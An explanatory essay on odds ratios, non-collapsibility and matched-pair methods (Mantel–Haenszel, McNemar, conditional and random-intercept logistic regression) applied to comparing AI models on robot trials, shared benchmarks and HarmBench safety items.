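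Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020) give the general argument in *Making apples from oranges*. An odds ratio of 9 turns an old failure rate x into a new one of 9x/(1 + 8x). The graph of this function bends downward, and for any such function the average of the outputs is lower than the output for the average input (Jensen's inequality). Here the average input is 30%, which gives an output of 79%, but the two outputs average 70%. When the common odds ratio is below 1, the graph bends upward. In both cases the overall odds ratio is closer to 1 than the common one. When the risk difference or risk ratio is constant, the graph is a straight line, so the overall value equals the common one. The two are also equal when the common odds ratio is 1, so non-collapsibility cannot make an effect appear where there is none.

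The pooled and overall odds ratios can differ greatly. In an example that Daniel and colleagues constructed, a covariate spreads the log-odds evenly over a range of 20 units. The odds ratio is 10 at every value of the covariate but about 1.6 overall.

Analysts can mistake this difference for confounding. Epidemiologists often decide whether to adjust for a variable by checking whether adjustment changes the estimate. Stratifying the invented data changes the odds ratio from 5.44 to 9, so an analyst using this rule would wrongly conclude that there is confounding. In *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference*, Greenland, Pearl and Robins (1999) stressed the need to distinguish confounding from noncollapsibility.

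### Conditional and marginal odds ratios

The odds ratio of 9 is conditional because it compares the models on tasks of the same category, while the 5.44 is marginal because it compares their overall success rates.

Mantel–Haenszel pooling and logistic regression with a term for each category both give an odds ratio of 9. Mantel–Haenszel takes a weighted average of the odds ratios in the two categories, which are both 9. The regression fits one shift in log-odds to both categories, and that shift is 2.20, the natural log of 9. If the analyst leaves the category out of the regression, the odds ratio is 5.44.

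*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Campbell and Jansen, 2026) describes the consequences for meta-analysis, where each stratum is a separate study. The regression's arm coefficient applies to each study population separately, but not to the populations combined. A study that enrolls both high-risk and low-risk patients will have an odds ratio closer to 1 than studies that enroll only one kind, even if the treatment multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. Pooling such studies biases the estimate toward 1. Pooling AI evaluations would cause the same bias if some used uniform prompts and others used a broad mixture.

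A marginal odds ratio also depends on the mix of tasks. If 90% of the tasks were easy, the overall failure rates would be 14% and 54%, and the marginal odds ratio would be 7.2 instead of 5.44. The risk difference would still be 40 percentage points.

Daniel and colleagues warn against treating "conditional" and "marginal" as synonyms for "adjusted" and "unadjusted". The first pair describes the quantity being estimated, and the second describes the analysis. An adjusted analysis can produce a marginal odds ratio if the analyst uses the regression to predict each model's failure rate on every task, averages the predictions for each model, and then computes the odds ratio from those averages.

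Karlson and Jann (2023), in *Marginal Odds Ratios*, recommend the marginal odds ratio to sociologists partly because there is only one. Each set of covariates has its own conditional odds ratio, so splitting the easy tasks into easier and harder ones would produce another. But the marginal odds ratio is unique only within a given population. The tpmorris newsletter gives the example of two identical trials, one in London and one in Aberdeen, whose marginal odds ratios are each still conditional on the city. Similarly, a benchmark's overall odds ratio is conditional on the benchmark.

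### Eight strata of robot trials

In real evaluations, the pooled and overall odds ratios often differ very little. In *FlowPRO*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. When the robot was about to fail, a human operator stopped it, rewound it to an earlier position and demonstrated the right movement. This gave the researchers a bad and a good continuation from the same starting point. Their training method, RPRO, makes the good movements more likely and the bad ones less likely. The baseline method, DAgger, adds the good movements to the training data and discards the bad ones.

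The researchers tested both methods on four two-armed robot tasks, starting from two base models, π0 and π0.5. Each combination of task and base model is a stratum with 100 trials per method.

| Task | Base model | RPRO successes | DAgger successes | Difference (points) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing cosmetics | π0 | 99 | 88 | 11 | 13.5 |
| Capping a pen | π0 | 98 | 83 | 15 | 10.0 |
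| Plugging in a USB lamp | π0 | 92 | 80 | 12 | 2.9 |
| Packing a pencil case | π0 | 93 | 83 | 10 | 2.7 |
| Packing cosmetics | π0.5 | 99 | 86 | 13 | 16.1 |
| Capping a pen | π0.5 | 99 | 86 | 13 | 16.1 |
| Plugging in a USB lamp | π0.5 | 95 | 82 | 13 | 4.2 |
| Packing a pencil case | π0.5 | 93 | 85 | 8 | 2.3 |
| All | | 768 of 800 | 673 of 800 | 11.9 | 4.53 |

Wu and colleagues report a Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio of 4.58 (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 6.87). Logistic regression on the same counts gives 4.57, and the crude odds ratio is 4.53. In each arm, the regression's fitted successes add up to the observed total (768 and 673), as they always do. Every stratum has 100 trials in each arm, so there is no confounding by stratum. The difference of about 1% between 4.57 and 4.53 is therefore due to non-collapsibility alone.

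The choice of measure matters far more here. RPRO succeeded in 96.0% of trials and DAgger in 84.1%, a ratio of 1.14, so it would be wrong to call RPRO four and a half times as successful. DAgger failed about four times as often as RPRO, in 15.9% of trials against 4.0%. A factory that pays for every dropped part might care most about that comparison. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of failure rates because failures are fairly rare.

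The number of trials per cell is not entirely clear, because the main results describe three training runs of 100 trials each, while the statistical appendix uses a total of 100. With 300 trials, the odds ratios would be the same but the interval would be narrower. The success rates of the three runs had standard deviations of 1.0 to 3.4 percentage points, which is no more than about what chance alone would produce with 100 trials per run. These data therefore show no sign of the extra variation between training runs that could have affected the fine-tuning experiment.

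### A pooled odds ratio of 137

Wu and colleagues also removed parts of their method to see which ones mattered. One version uses only direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to favor the good movement over the bad one. DPO constrains only the gap between the two, so training can make both movements less likely, as long as the bad one's probability falls more. The robot may then do something that resembles neither. The researchers tested this version on the cosmetics task after one round of training, with objects placed either in regions the robot had seen in training or in new ones.

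The paper reports success rates for these runs, not counts. The counts below are reconstructed from those rates, assuming 100 trials per cell. They reproduce the fraction in the paper's footnote, 16,823/123, which gives the pooled odds ratio of 136.8.

| Object positions | RPRO successes | DPO successes | Success ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 94 of 100 | 13 of 100 | 7.2 | 105 |
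| New | 91 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 18.2 | 192 |
| Both | 185 of 200 | 18 of 200 | 10.3 | 124.7 |

RPRO succeeded 92.5% of the time and DPO 9.0%, so RPRO succeeded about ten times as often. The odds ratio is 137, more than ten times as large as the ratio of success rates. Both figures are correct, but the odds ratio alone would give most readers a badly wrong idea of the two success rates.

The pooled odds ratio (136.8) differs from the overall odds ratio (124.7) partly because the two strata have different odds ratios, 105 and 192. The pooled figure is their average, with 63% of the weight on familiar positions, though the difference between them could easily be chance (p = 0.43). The other reason is non-collapsibility, which a logistic regression isolates by assuming the same odds ratio in both strata. The regression estimates that common odds ratio at 140.2, but its fitted rates still imply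 an overall odds ratio of 124.7.

Karlson and Jann give an approximation that shows what drives the shrinkage:

log(marginal odds ratio) ≈ log(conditional odds ratio) / √(1 + 0.35β²v)

where β is the effect of the covariate on the log-odds and v is the covariate's variance. In the regression, familiar positions raise the log-odds of success by 0.75, and v is 0.25 for two equally large strata. The formula then gives 124.5, almost exactly right. The logarithm shrinks by only 2.4%, but at this size that takes 11% off the odds ratio. The formula assumes a bell-shaped covariate and is cruder when strata lie far apart. For the invented tasks it gives 6.3 instead of 5.44.

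Sampling error is much larger than either source of the gap. A rough 95% interval for the regression's odds ratio of 140.2 is 66 to 298. Wu and colleagues gave no interval for the pooled odds ratio because the usual formula is unreliable with so few DPO successes.

### Does an odds ratio carry over to other baselines?

Statisticians disagree about whether the odds ratio is a good summary. In *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*, Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020) want medical researchers to use the odds ratio instead of the risk ratio. They argue that as an outcome becomes more common, the risk ratio moves toward 1 even when the strength of the association is fixed, whereas the odds ratio can stay the same. The odds ratio would then be "portable", meaning that a doctor could take it from a trial and apply it to a patient with a different baseline risk r,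 calculating the patient's risk under treatment as r × OR/(1 + r(OR − 1)).

The robot trials support the mathematical part of this argument. Multiplying DAgger's 88% success rate in the first stratum by the overall success ratio of 1.14 gives 100.4%, which is impossible. Applying the odds ratio of 4.58 gives 97.1%, close to the 99% observed. *Pitfalls of using the risk ratio in meta‐analysis* describes the same constraint on risk ratios. The odds ratio is also symmetric, as Colnet and colleagues note. If one counts failures instead of successes, it becomes 1/4.58, which carries the same information. But one can't tell from the success ratio of 1.14 that failures fell by three quarters.

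But an odds ratio isn't necessarily constant just because it can be. In *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"*, Xiao, Chu and colleagues (2021) call the argument circular, because it assumes a model with a constant odds ratio and then concludes that the odds ratio is portable. They examined how odds ratios and risk ratios varied with baseline risk in 20,198 meta-analyses and found that neither measure was portable everywhere.

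Doi and colleagues analyzed 140,620 trials and found no association between the odds ratio and how common the outcome was. However, they did not group the trials by meta-analysis, so they were comparing different treatments for different diseases. Their finding is therefore weak evidence that any one treatment's odds ratio stays the same when the baseline changes.

Sometimes another measure varies less across strata than the odds ratio. In stroke data that Colnet and colleagues discuss, blood-pressure treatment reduced the risk by 40% both in patients with a baseline risk of 1.5% and in those with a baseline risk of 20%. The odds ratios were 0.60 and 0.55, and the risk differences were 0.6 and 8 percentage points. In the robot trials, the risk difference and the success ratio both vary less than the odds ratio. The risk differences range from 8 to 15 points (test for constancy, p = 0.97),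 the success ratios from 1.09 to 1.18 (p = 0.98), and the odds ratios from 2.3 to 16.1 (Breslow–Day test, p = 0.19). The fine-tuning data fit a constant odds ratio somewhat better. None of these tests rules out a constant effect, but they give no reason to prefer the odds ratio by default.

Other researchers object to the odds ratio because it is non-collapsible. Whitcomb and Naimi (2020), in *Defining, Quantifying, and Interpreting “Noncollapsibility” in Epidemiologic Studies of Measures of “Effect”*, say that conditional odds ratios are hard to compare across studies and suggest modeling risk ratios or risk differences instead. Colnet and colleagues favor the risk difference because an analyst applying it to a new population needs to account only for variables that change the difference, and can ignore those that change only the baseline.

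The numbers partly support them. In the invented example the risk difference is 40 points for any mix of tasks, and in the robot trials the average of the eight differences is exactly the overall difference. But a failure rate of 70% cannot rise by 40 points, and in the stroke data the risk difference varies more than tenfold with the baseline. Daniel and colleagues regard non-collapsibility as an unavoidable consequence of using a model that keeps probabilities between 0 and 1.

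Non-collapsibility causes errors when someone applies a conditional odds ratio to an overall baseline rate. Applying an odds ratio of 9 to the old model's 30% overall failure rate predicts a 79% failure rate for the new model, but the true rate is 70%. Applying it to each stratum separately correctly gives 50% and 90%, which average to 70%. The conditional odds ratio is therefore a usable summary for anyone who also has the baseline rate in each stratum. Without those rates, the two overall rates are more informative.

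### When the gap is negligible

The gap between the conditional and marginal odds ratios is small if the event is rare in every stratum and both arms. Whitcomb and Naimi calculated both ratios for an exposure and an unrelated risk factor that each multiply the odds of a disease. If the baseline odds are 0.01 and each multiplies them by 3, the conditional odds ratio is 3 and the marginal odds ratio is 2.97. With baseline odds of 0.11 and a factor of 10 for each, the conditional ratio is 10 but the marginal ratio is only 6.38.

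A low baseline risk does not by itself bring the marginal odds ratio close to the conditional one. If the baseline odds are 0.01 and the exposure and the risk factor each multiply the odds by 10, the marginal odds ratio is only 7.69, because people with both have a risk of about 50%. The two ratios are also close when the event is nearly universal, since its absence is then rare. This helps explain why the gap is so small in the comparison with DAgger.

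The gap is also small if the strata have similar rates. Campbell and Jansen suggest looking more closely when baselines differ by more than one or two units of log-odds.

| Comparison | Baseline rates | Spread in log-odds | Conditional odds ratio | Marginal odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPRO and DAgger | 80% to 88% | 0.6 | 4.57 | 4.53 |
| RPRO and DPO | 5% to 13% | 1.0 | 140.2 | 124.7 |
| Invented tasks | 10% and 50% | 2.2 | 9 | 5.44 |

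Pearce (2026), in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, considers the problem trivial in most epidemiology. In his example, exposure doubles the risk from 20% to 40% in men and from 10% to 20% in women. The crude odds ratio is 2.43 and the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio is 2.50, a small difference even though 22.5% of the participants fall ill. He expects serious differences only where the odds are very large in at least some subgroups.

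Such conditions are unusual for diseases but common in AI evaluations. A model may solve some benchmark questions almost every time and others almost never. Success rates of 5% on one question and 95% on another differ by 5.9 in log-odds, so the pooled and overall odds ratios can be far apart when each question is its own stratum.

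## Two models on the same questions, with each question as a stratum

Benchmarks usually give both models the same questions, so the smallest possible stratum is a single question with one answer from each model. Stratifying by question removes differences in difficulty from the comparison, but it leaves only two answers per stratum. Unlike ordinary logistic regression, the Mantel–Haenszel method is reliable with strata this small.

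### Only the disagreements count

In this invented example, models A and B each answer the same 1,000 questions once. In each question's table, a and b count A's right and wrong answers, and c and d count B's. Either a or b is 1 and the other is 0, and the same is true of c and d, so only four tables are possible.

| Model A | Model B | ad | bc | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0 | 0 | 800 |
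| Right | Wrong | 1 | 0 | 30 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 1 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 155 |

Every stratum has n = 2, so n cancels and the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio is the number of questions that only A gets right divided by the number that only B gets right, which is 30/15, or 2. Statisticians call these 45 questions discordant and the other 955 concordant.

Model A scores 83.0% and model B 81.5%, a difference of (30 − 15)/1,000, or 1.5 percentage points. The odds ratio computed from these overall scores is only 1.11, while the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio is 2, an extreme case of non-collapsibility. The ratio of 2 means that when exactly one model is right, it is A twice as often as B. The ratio would still be 2 if the same 30 and 15 questions came from a benchmark of 100 questions, where the accuracy gap would be 15 points.

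The companion test simplifies too. If the models are equally good, A should supply the right answer in half of the discordant questions, or 22.5. The variance is 1/4 per discordant question, 11.25 in total. The squared excess of 7.5 divided by 11.25 gives 5.0 (p = 0.025). With f and g for the two discordant counts, the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel statistic is

(f − g)²/(f + g),

which is McNemar's test of 1947. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses it to compare models on the same sentence pairs, with a continuity correction that subtracts 1 from the absolute difference before squaring. Here the correction lowers the statistic to 4.36 (p = 0.037). An exact binomial calculation gives p = 0.036. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* prefers the uncorrected version or the "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result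 and here gives 0.026.

The Ukrainian study justifies the test by saying that concordant pairs "carry no information about a difference". Concordant pairs don't show which model is better, but their number does affect the size of the accuracy gap.

| Comparison | Questions | Discordant | Odds ratio | Accuracy gap (points) | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models A and B | 1,000 | 30 v 15 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.036 |
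| Language model and PriorProof | 76 | 15 v 8 | 1.9 | 9.2 | 0.21 |
| DRAGO and zero-shot | 20 | 8 v 1 | 8.0 | 35 | 0.039 |

The second row comes from *PriorProof* (2026), which compares a computed score for how novel a proof's technique is with a language model's judgments. The row's odds ratio is almost the same as in the invented example, and its accuracy gap is six times as large, but 23 discordant pairs are too few to rule out chance. The third row is a teaching example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), in which the repair method DRAGO corrects eight wrong answers and makes one right answer wrong.

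### Why ordinary regression squares the odds ratio

A logistic regression with one intercept per question describes the probability p of a right answer to question i by

log(p/(1 − p)) = αᵢ + βx,

where x is 1 for model A and 0 for model B. This is the regression from the fine-tuning example, but with two answers behind each intercept instead of 720.

Whatever the value of β, the fit keeps improving as αᵢ rises if both models get a question right, and as αᵢ falls if both get it wrong. These concordant questions therefore do not affect the estimate of β.

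At the maximum of the likelihood, the two fitted probabilities for a discordant question must add up to 1, the observed number of right answers. Their log-odds are therefore opposite, so αᵢ + β = −αᵢ and αᵢ = −β/2. Model A's fitted log-odds are then β/2 in every discordant question. Its fitted probabilities must also add up to its observed 30 right answers in the 45 discordant questions, so each is 2/3, with log-odds of log 2. So β/2 = log 2, and the estimated odds ratio is 4.

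The same steps give (f/g)² for any counts f and g. IARC's *Conditional Logistic Regression for Matched Sets*, another chapter of Breslow and Day's textbook, has this derivation, and *An Asymptotic Result of Conditional Logistic Regression Estimator* (He and Ouyang, 2020) states the result as a doubling of the log odds ratio. In the textbook's data on estrogen use and endometrial cancer, 29 of the 63 pairs of women are discordant in one direction and 3 in the other. The proper estimate of the odds ratio is 29/3, or about 9.7, but ordinary regression would give (29/3)², or about 93.

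Adding questions does not help logistic regression, because each new question adds an intercept that must be estimated from only two answers. Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott described this incidental-parameter problem in 1948. *Estimating grouped data models with a binary dependent variable and fixed effects* (2018) says that the imprecision of the intercepts "leaks" into the estimate of interest. Mantel–Haenszel estimates no intercepts, so if all questions share an odds ratio, its errors average out as questions are added.

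The regression's standard error is also wrong. Doubling the log odds ratio doubles its sampling error, from 0.316 to 0.632 in the example, but the software would report 0.447. The ratio of estimate to standard error is therefore always too large by a factor of √2. For two equally good models, the estimate is centered on the correct value of 1, but a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% has an actual rate of about 17%. *probitfe and logitfe* (2016) warns more generally that intervals from such models can miss the true value far too often, even in large samples.

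### How the bias shrinks with more answers

Evaluators can sample several answers per question from each model. IARC's chapter gives the long-run estimates for sets of cases and controls, and the same algebra applies to answers from two models. The last column is based on a rule of thumb explained below.

| Answers per model per question | Ordinary regression, true odds ratio 2 | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|
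| 1 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 2.51 to 2.53 | 2.52 |
| 5 | | 2.16 |
| 10 | about 2.08 | 2.07 |

Ordinary regression inflates the log odds ratio by a factor of about N/(N − 1), where N is the total number of answers to each question. The factor comes from the same difference between dividing by n and by n − 1 that separated the two test statistics in the fine-tuning example. With 720 answers per stratum, it is 1.001. This approximation is less accurate for large effects. With ten answers per model and a true odds ratio of 10, it predicts an estimated odds ratio 13% too high, while IARC gives about 15%.

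Repeated answers reduce the bias only if they are new draws from the model. In He and Ouyang's simulation of sets of three observations, the true coefficient was 0.5, and conditional logistic regression, the remedy described below, gave an estimate of 0.504. Copying every observation ten times raised that estimate to 0.765, close to the 0.801 from ordinary logistic regression. In the example with 30 and 15 discordant questions, ten identical answers per question from each model would leave the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio at 2 and the ordinary regression estimate at 4, but would raise the conditional regression estimate from 2 to 3.7.

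Language models often give the same answer when asked the same question again. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested how earlier verdicts in a conversation affect a model's next one, using 63 items and 12 models. Each model judged each item ten times at temperature 1, which leaves randomness in the output. In fresh conversations, the repeated verdicts agreed 96.9% of the time on average, and most combinations of model and item gave the same verdict every time.

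If the answers never vary, a question's odds ratio is zero, infinite or undefined, so there is no common odds ratio to estimate. The figure of 2 is then only a ratio between two counts of questions. It is safer to count each question once, or to compare the models' average scores on each question, than to include ten nearly identical answers in a regression.

### Conditional logistic regression

The first remedy removes the intercepts from the calculation. Given that exactly one model answers question i correctly, the probability that it is model A is

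ψ/(1 + ψ),

where ψ is the common odds ratio. The intercept raises the odds of both possible outcomes by the same factor and cancels. The likelihood for all discordant questions is therefore ψ^f/(1 + ψ)^(f+g), which is largest at ψ = f/g. For two answers per question, conditional logistic regression thus gives the same estimate as Mantel–Haenszel. With more answers, it conditions on the number of right answers to each question, and the two can differ.

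Sjölander, Johansson and colleagues (2012), in *Analysis of 1:1 Matched Cohort Studies and Twin Studies*, discuss a medical design with the same structure, which pairs an exposed person with an unexposed person who shares their background characteristics. They give the standard error of the log odds ratio as √(1/f + 1/g), where f and g are the discordant counts. For counts of 30 and 15, the standard error is 0.316, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.08 to 3.72. University of Virginia Library's *Matched Case-Control Studies and Conditional Logistic Regression* works through an example relating smoking to low birth weight in 56 pairs of infants. The discordant counts are 22 and 8, and both the simple ratio and the regression give an odds ratio of 2.75 (95% interval 1.22 to 6.18).

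The method assumes that the odds ratio is the same for every question, but makes no assumption about how difficulty varies between questions. If the odds ratios differ, the result is a weighted average of them. Each question's weight is the probability that B gets it right and A gets it wrong, so a question that both models nearly always answer correctly has little weight. Conditional regression also assumes that the two models' answers to a given question are independent. That could fail if, for example, an evaluator picks a random prompt wording for each question and uses it for both models. Sjölander and colleagues show that such dependence generally biases the estimate, but not when the odds ratio is 1 for every question.

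In conditional logistic regression, the effect of anything constant within a question, such as its topic, cancels along with the question's intercept. The regression therefore cannot estimate whether history questions are harder than physics questions, though with an interaction term it can estimate whether A's advantage is larger in history. It also cannot estimate a risk difference, because the cancellation works only for odds.

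Conditional logistic regression also discards the concordant questions, which contain information about other variables in the regression. Tennenbaum and Kapelner (2026), in *Improved Conditional Logistic Regression using Information in Concordant Pairs with Software*, recover some of this information. They estimate the effects of the other variables from the concordant pairs, then use the results as a prior, a starting estimate with a stated uncertainty, when analyzing the discordant pairs. In their simulations, this increased the chance of detecting a real effect, most noticeably in small samples. The method doesn't help when the regression contains only the model and the question, because there are no other effects to estimate.

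### A random intercept for each question

The second remedy keeps the intercepts but treats them as draws from a distribution, usually a normal one. The regression then estimates the mean and variance of that distribution instead of 1,000 separate values. This adds an assumption about how difficulty varies, but the concordant questions now contribute information, and the fitted regression can predict each model's accuracy as well as estimate the odds ratio.

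For pairs, the assumption that the random intercepts are normally distributed is fairly harmless. Sjölander and colleagues cite a 1994 result by Neuhaus and others that, under mild conditions, the random-intercept estimate equals the conditional one even if the distribution is not normal. In the example with models A and B, the random-intercept estimate is again 2.

The conditions can fail when the two members of a pair are no more alike than members of different pairs. In the birth-weight data, pairs in which both mothers smoked were slightly less common than chance would predict. A random-intercept regression would estimate a variance of zero and give 2.88, the odds ratio that ignores the pairing, instead of 2.75.

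Benchmarks tend to have the opposite problem. Models A and B agree on 95.5% of the questions, and the normal distribution needs a standard deviation of about 12 units of log-odds to reproduce that. About seven questions in eight would then have a success probability below 5% or above 95%. Variances this extreme make the calculation prone to numerical error, and they also occur in real data. *Generative AI as a Safety Net for Survey Question Refinement* (2025) reports a question variance of 49.3 in one of its regressions, a standard deviation of 7.

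A random intercept also needs enough questions to estimate its variance. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a pilot on whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, had only 20 items, which identify the variance weakly. Its analysis plan therefore used a marginal regression with standard errors clustered by item instead of random intercepts. This is reasonable, but it changes the estimand. For models A and B, a marginal regression would give 1.11 instead of 2.

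### Zero counts and separation

If model B is never right where A is wrong, then g = 0 and the odds ratio f/g is infinite, but the data may still be informative. With 6 discordant questions, all in A's favor, the exact test gives p = 0.03, and the exact 95% interval starts at 1.18 and has no upper limit. Intervals based on the standard error are also poor when a count is small but not zero. For the 29 and 3 pairs in the cancer data, the regression's interval ends at 31.7, while the exact interval in IARC's *Classical Methods of Analysis of Matched Data* ends at 49.6.

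In a regression, the same difficulty is called separation. A variable or combination of variables predicts the outcome perfectly, so the likelihood keeps rising as a coefficient approaches infinity, and the software stops at an arbitrary large number. The survey-question study appears to contain an example. In one of its regressions, for a label applied to language models' output, the second model's coefficient is 27.54, with a standard error of 76.01. Taken literally, that coefficient means an odds ratio of about 900 billion. Presumably the first model's output almost never received that label.

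Penalized regression is the usual way to keep the estimates finite. It subtracts from the log-likelihood a penalty that grows as coefficients become extreme. David Firth proposed the best-known version in 1993. Applied to the conditional likelihood for pairs, it adds half a question to each discordant count, so the odds ratio becomes (f + ½)/(g + ½). For counts of 30 and 15, this is 1.97, almost the same as the unpenalized 2, and for counts of 6 and 0 it is 13 rather than infinite.

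The estimate of 13 depends heavily on the penalty, since the data alone are compatible with any value above 1.18. An evaluator should therefore report the counts and the interval next to it. Tennenbaum and Kapelner included a related prior in their simulations and found that the false-positive rate was too low in some settings and too high in others. Penalizing the arm's coefficient also does not remove the incidental-parameter bias, so an analyst with one answer per model still needs conditional regression or a random intercept, and can add the penalty to either.

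### Six models on 1,497 questions

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) fits a linear model to scores of 0 and 1 instead of modeling odds. A linear model can include a term for every question without the bias described above, because subtracting each question's average score removes the question's effect exactly. Its coefficients are differences in accuracy, which are collapsible. For two models, the method reproduces the paired standard error from *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

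The data are stored answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Mandujano Reyes sampled 1,497 of the questions in proportion to the size of each subject and compared six open models with about 6 or 7 billion parameters. Their accuracies ranged from 23.8% for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 to 29.1% for Mistral-7B-v0.1.

The published difference and standard error for those two models imply that only Mistral-7B-v0.1 answered correctly on about 226 questions, and only the other model did on about 146. The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio is therefore about 1.55, while the odds ratio of the overall accuracies is 1.31. A logistic regression with one intercept per question would give 2.4.

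A test of whether all six models are equally accurate gave p = 0.013 without accounting for which question each answer belonged to, and p = 0.0005 after accounting for it. A Friedman test, which uses only the models' rankings within each question, was consistent with the second result.

In an earlier draft, Mandujano Reyes fitted a mixed model with a random intercept for the subject but mistakenly omitted one for the question. Every AI model answers the same questions in every subject, so differences between subjects largely cancel out of the comparison anyway, and the variation that pairing removes is between questions within a subject. Without the question intercept, the standard error of a difference between two AI models was 1.57 percentage points, close to the value for models tested on separate questions. The draft wrongly presented the discrepancy with the paired tests as a disagreement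 between two defensible methods.

| Random intercepts | Unexplained variance | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject only | 0.1834 | 1.57 |
| Subject and question | 0.1265 | 1.30 |

The standard error is √(2 × unexplained variance/1,497), which reproduces both figures. The paired tests give about 1.28. Including the question in the analysis improves precision as much as testing 45% more questions would.

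Six models make 15 pairs, and with that many tests some differences can look significant by chance. In a simulation with four equally good models and 400 shared questions, uncorrected tests found at least one false difference 19% of the time. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, reduced this to 4%. On the real data, 5 of the 15 paired comparisons were significant before correction and 3 after it. Two of those three were also significant in the mixed model with both intercepts. The third, Mistral-7B-v0.1 against Yi-6B, had a p-value of 0.0034 in that model, just above the corrected threshold of 0.0033.

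## HarmBench items, matched by ability bands or by a regression

An evaluator comparing two models can use a benchmark's questions as strata. An evaluator can also treat the models as cases, stratify them by ability, and compute an odds ratio for each question. This odds ratio shows whether two groups of models that do equally well overall also do equally well on that question. Educational testers developed this kind of analysis to find exam questions that are unfair to some students, and researchers now apply it to safety benchmarks.

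### Differential item functioning

A test item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if equally able people from two groups have different chances of answering it correctly. A math problem about baseball, for example, may be harder for students who have never seen the game. Testers distinguish DIF from impact, a difference in the groups' average performance. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, stress the need to "compare the comparable".

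Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, applied the Mantel–Haenszel method to this problem at the Educational Testing Service. The manual page for Stata's *difmh* command describes the standard version, in which every possible total score is a stratum. Students with a perfect score or a score of zero drop out of the calculation, because everyone in their stratum gave the same response to the item. In the manual's example, 1,500 students answered nine mathematics and science questions. After matching, four questions still had significantly different odds for male and female students, with odds ratios from 0.70 to 1.61. Two favored male students and two favored female students.

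ETS also classifies items by effect size. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) translates the ETS thresholds into odds ratios of about 1.53 for a moderate effect and 1.89 for a large one. At an odds ratio of 1.89, if half of one group answers a question correctly, about 35% of equally able members of the other group do.

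The logistic version, which Swaminathan and Rogers proposed in 1990, uses ability as a continuous variable:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α + βθ + γG + δθG,

where p is the probability of a correct answer, θ is ability, and G is 1 for one group and 0 for the other. If δ is zero, the group effect γ is the same at every ability level, which testers call uniform DIF. Otherwise the effect changes with ability and may even reverse. The Mantel–Haenszel method is designed for uniform DIF. In simulations of uniform DIF by Cichrová and colleagues, the two methods' effect sizes had a correlation of 0.91, but the methods can still disagree about which items to flag.

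### The HarmBench audit

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) ran both methods on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful behavior. They took the responses from HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard. Two language models grade each response on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted only a perfect score from both as a pass. Their data cover 81 models and 398 items, with an overall pass rate of 67%. Three other HELM data sets on harmful requests had pass rates of 92% to 94%, too high to show much about how models differ.

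The main comparison is between 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. If HarmBench measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests, models with the same tendency should have the same chance of passing an item, whoever developed them. Stewart and colleagues call this tendency a model's ability and estimate it with item response theory, which describes the probability p of a pass by

log(p/(1 − p)) = a(θ − b),

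where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of a pass rises with ability.

For the Mantel–Haenszel analysis, they sorted the models into three ability bands and computed an odds ratio for each item, pooled across the bands. For the logistic analysis, they fitted the regression above without the interaction term δ and added a ridge penalty, which shrinks coefficients toward zero.

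To set the cutoffs, they simulated 5,000 sets of responses in which the developer makes no difference once ability is known. They ran each method on every simulated set and recorded the largest effect for any item. They flagged a real item if its effect exceeded 95% of these maxima. If the simulation is realistic, the chance of one or more false flags among all the items is about 5%.

| Matching | Mantel–Haenszel flags | Logistic flags |
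|---|---|---|
| One score for all items | 13 | 17 |
| Three scores, by response type | 1 | 2 |
| Seven scores, by harm domain | 2 | 5 |

The totals are similar, but the two methods flag some different items. With three scores, Mantel–Haenszel flags one contextual item, which embeds a harmful request in a longer scenario, while logistic regression flags two standard items, which state the request directly. With seven scores, both methods flag cybercrime items, and the regression also flags one item on misinformation.

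A single flag is weak evidence because each score has its own cutoff. The chance of at least one false flag could be as high as 15% with three scores and 35% with seven.

The strict cutoff, however, misses many milder differences. Stewart and colleagues also report a looser cutoff, set separately for each item, that about 20 of the 398 items should exceed by chance. With the single score, 94 items exceed it under Mantel–Haenszel and 102 under the regression. With three scores, 50 and 46 do. Under Mantel–Haenszel, using three scores instead of one thus cuts the number of items above the strict cutoff by more than 90%, but cuts the number above the looser cutoff, after subtracting the 20 or so expected by chance, by only about 60%.

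### What can separate the two methods

With only three ability bands, models in the same band can still differ in ability. Suppose the log-odds of passing an item are 2θ for both developers, where θ is the model's ability. In the middle band, one developer's models have an ability of 0.3 and the other's have −0.3. Their pass rates are 65% and 35%, which gives an odds ratio of 3.3 even though the developer makes no difference at a given ability. A logistic regression on developer and θ would give the correct odds ratio of 1.

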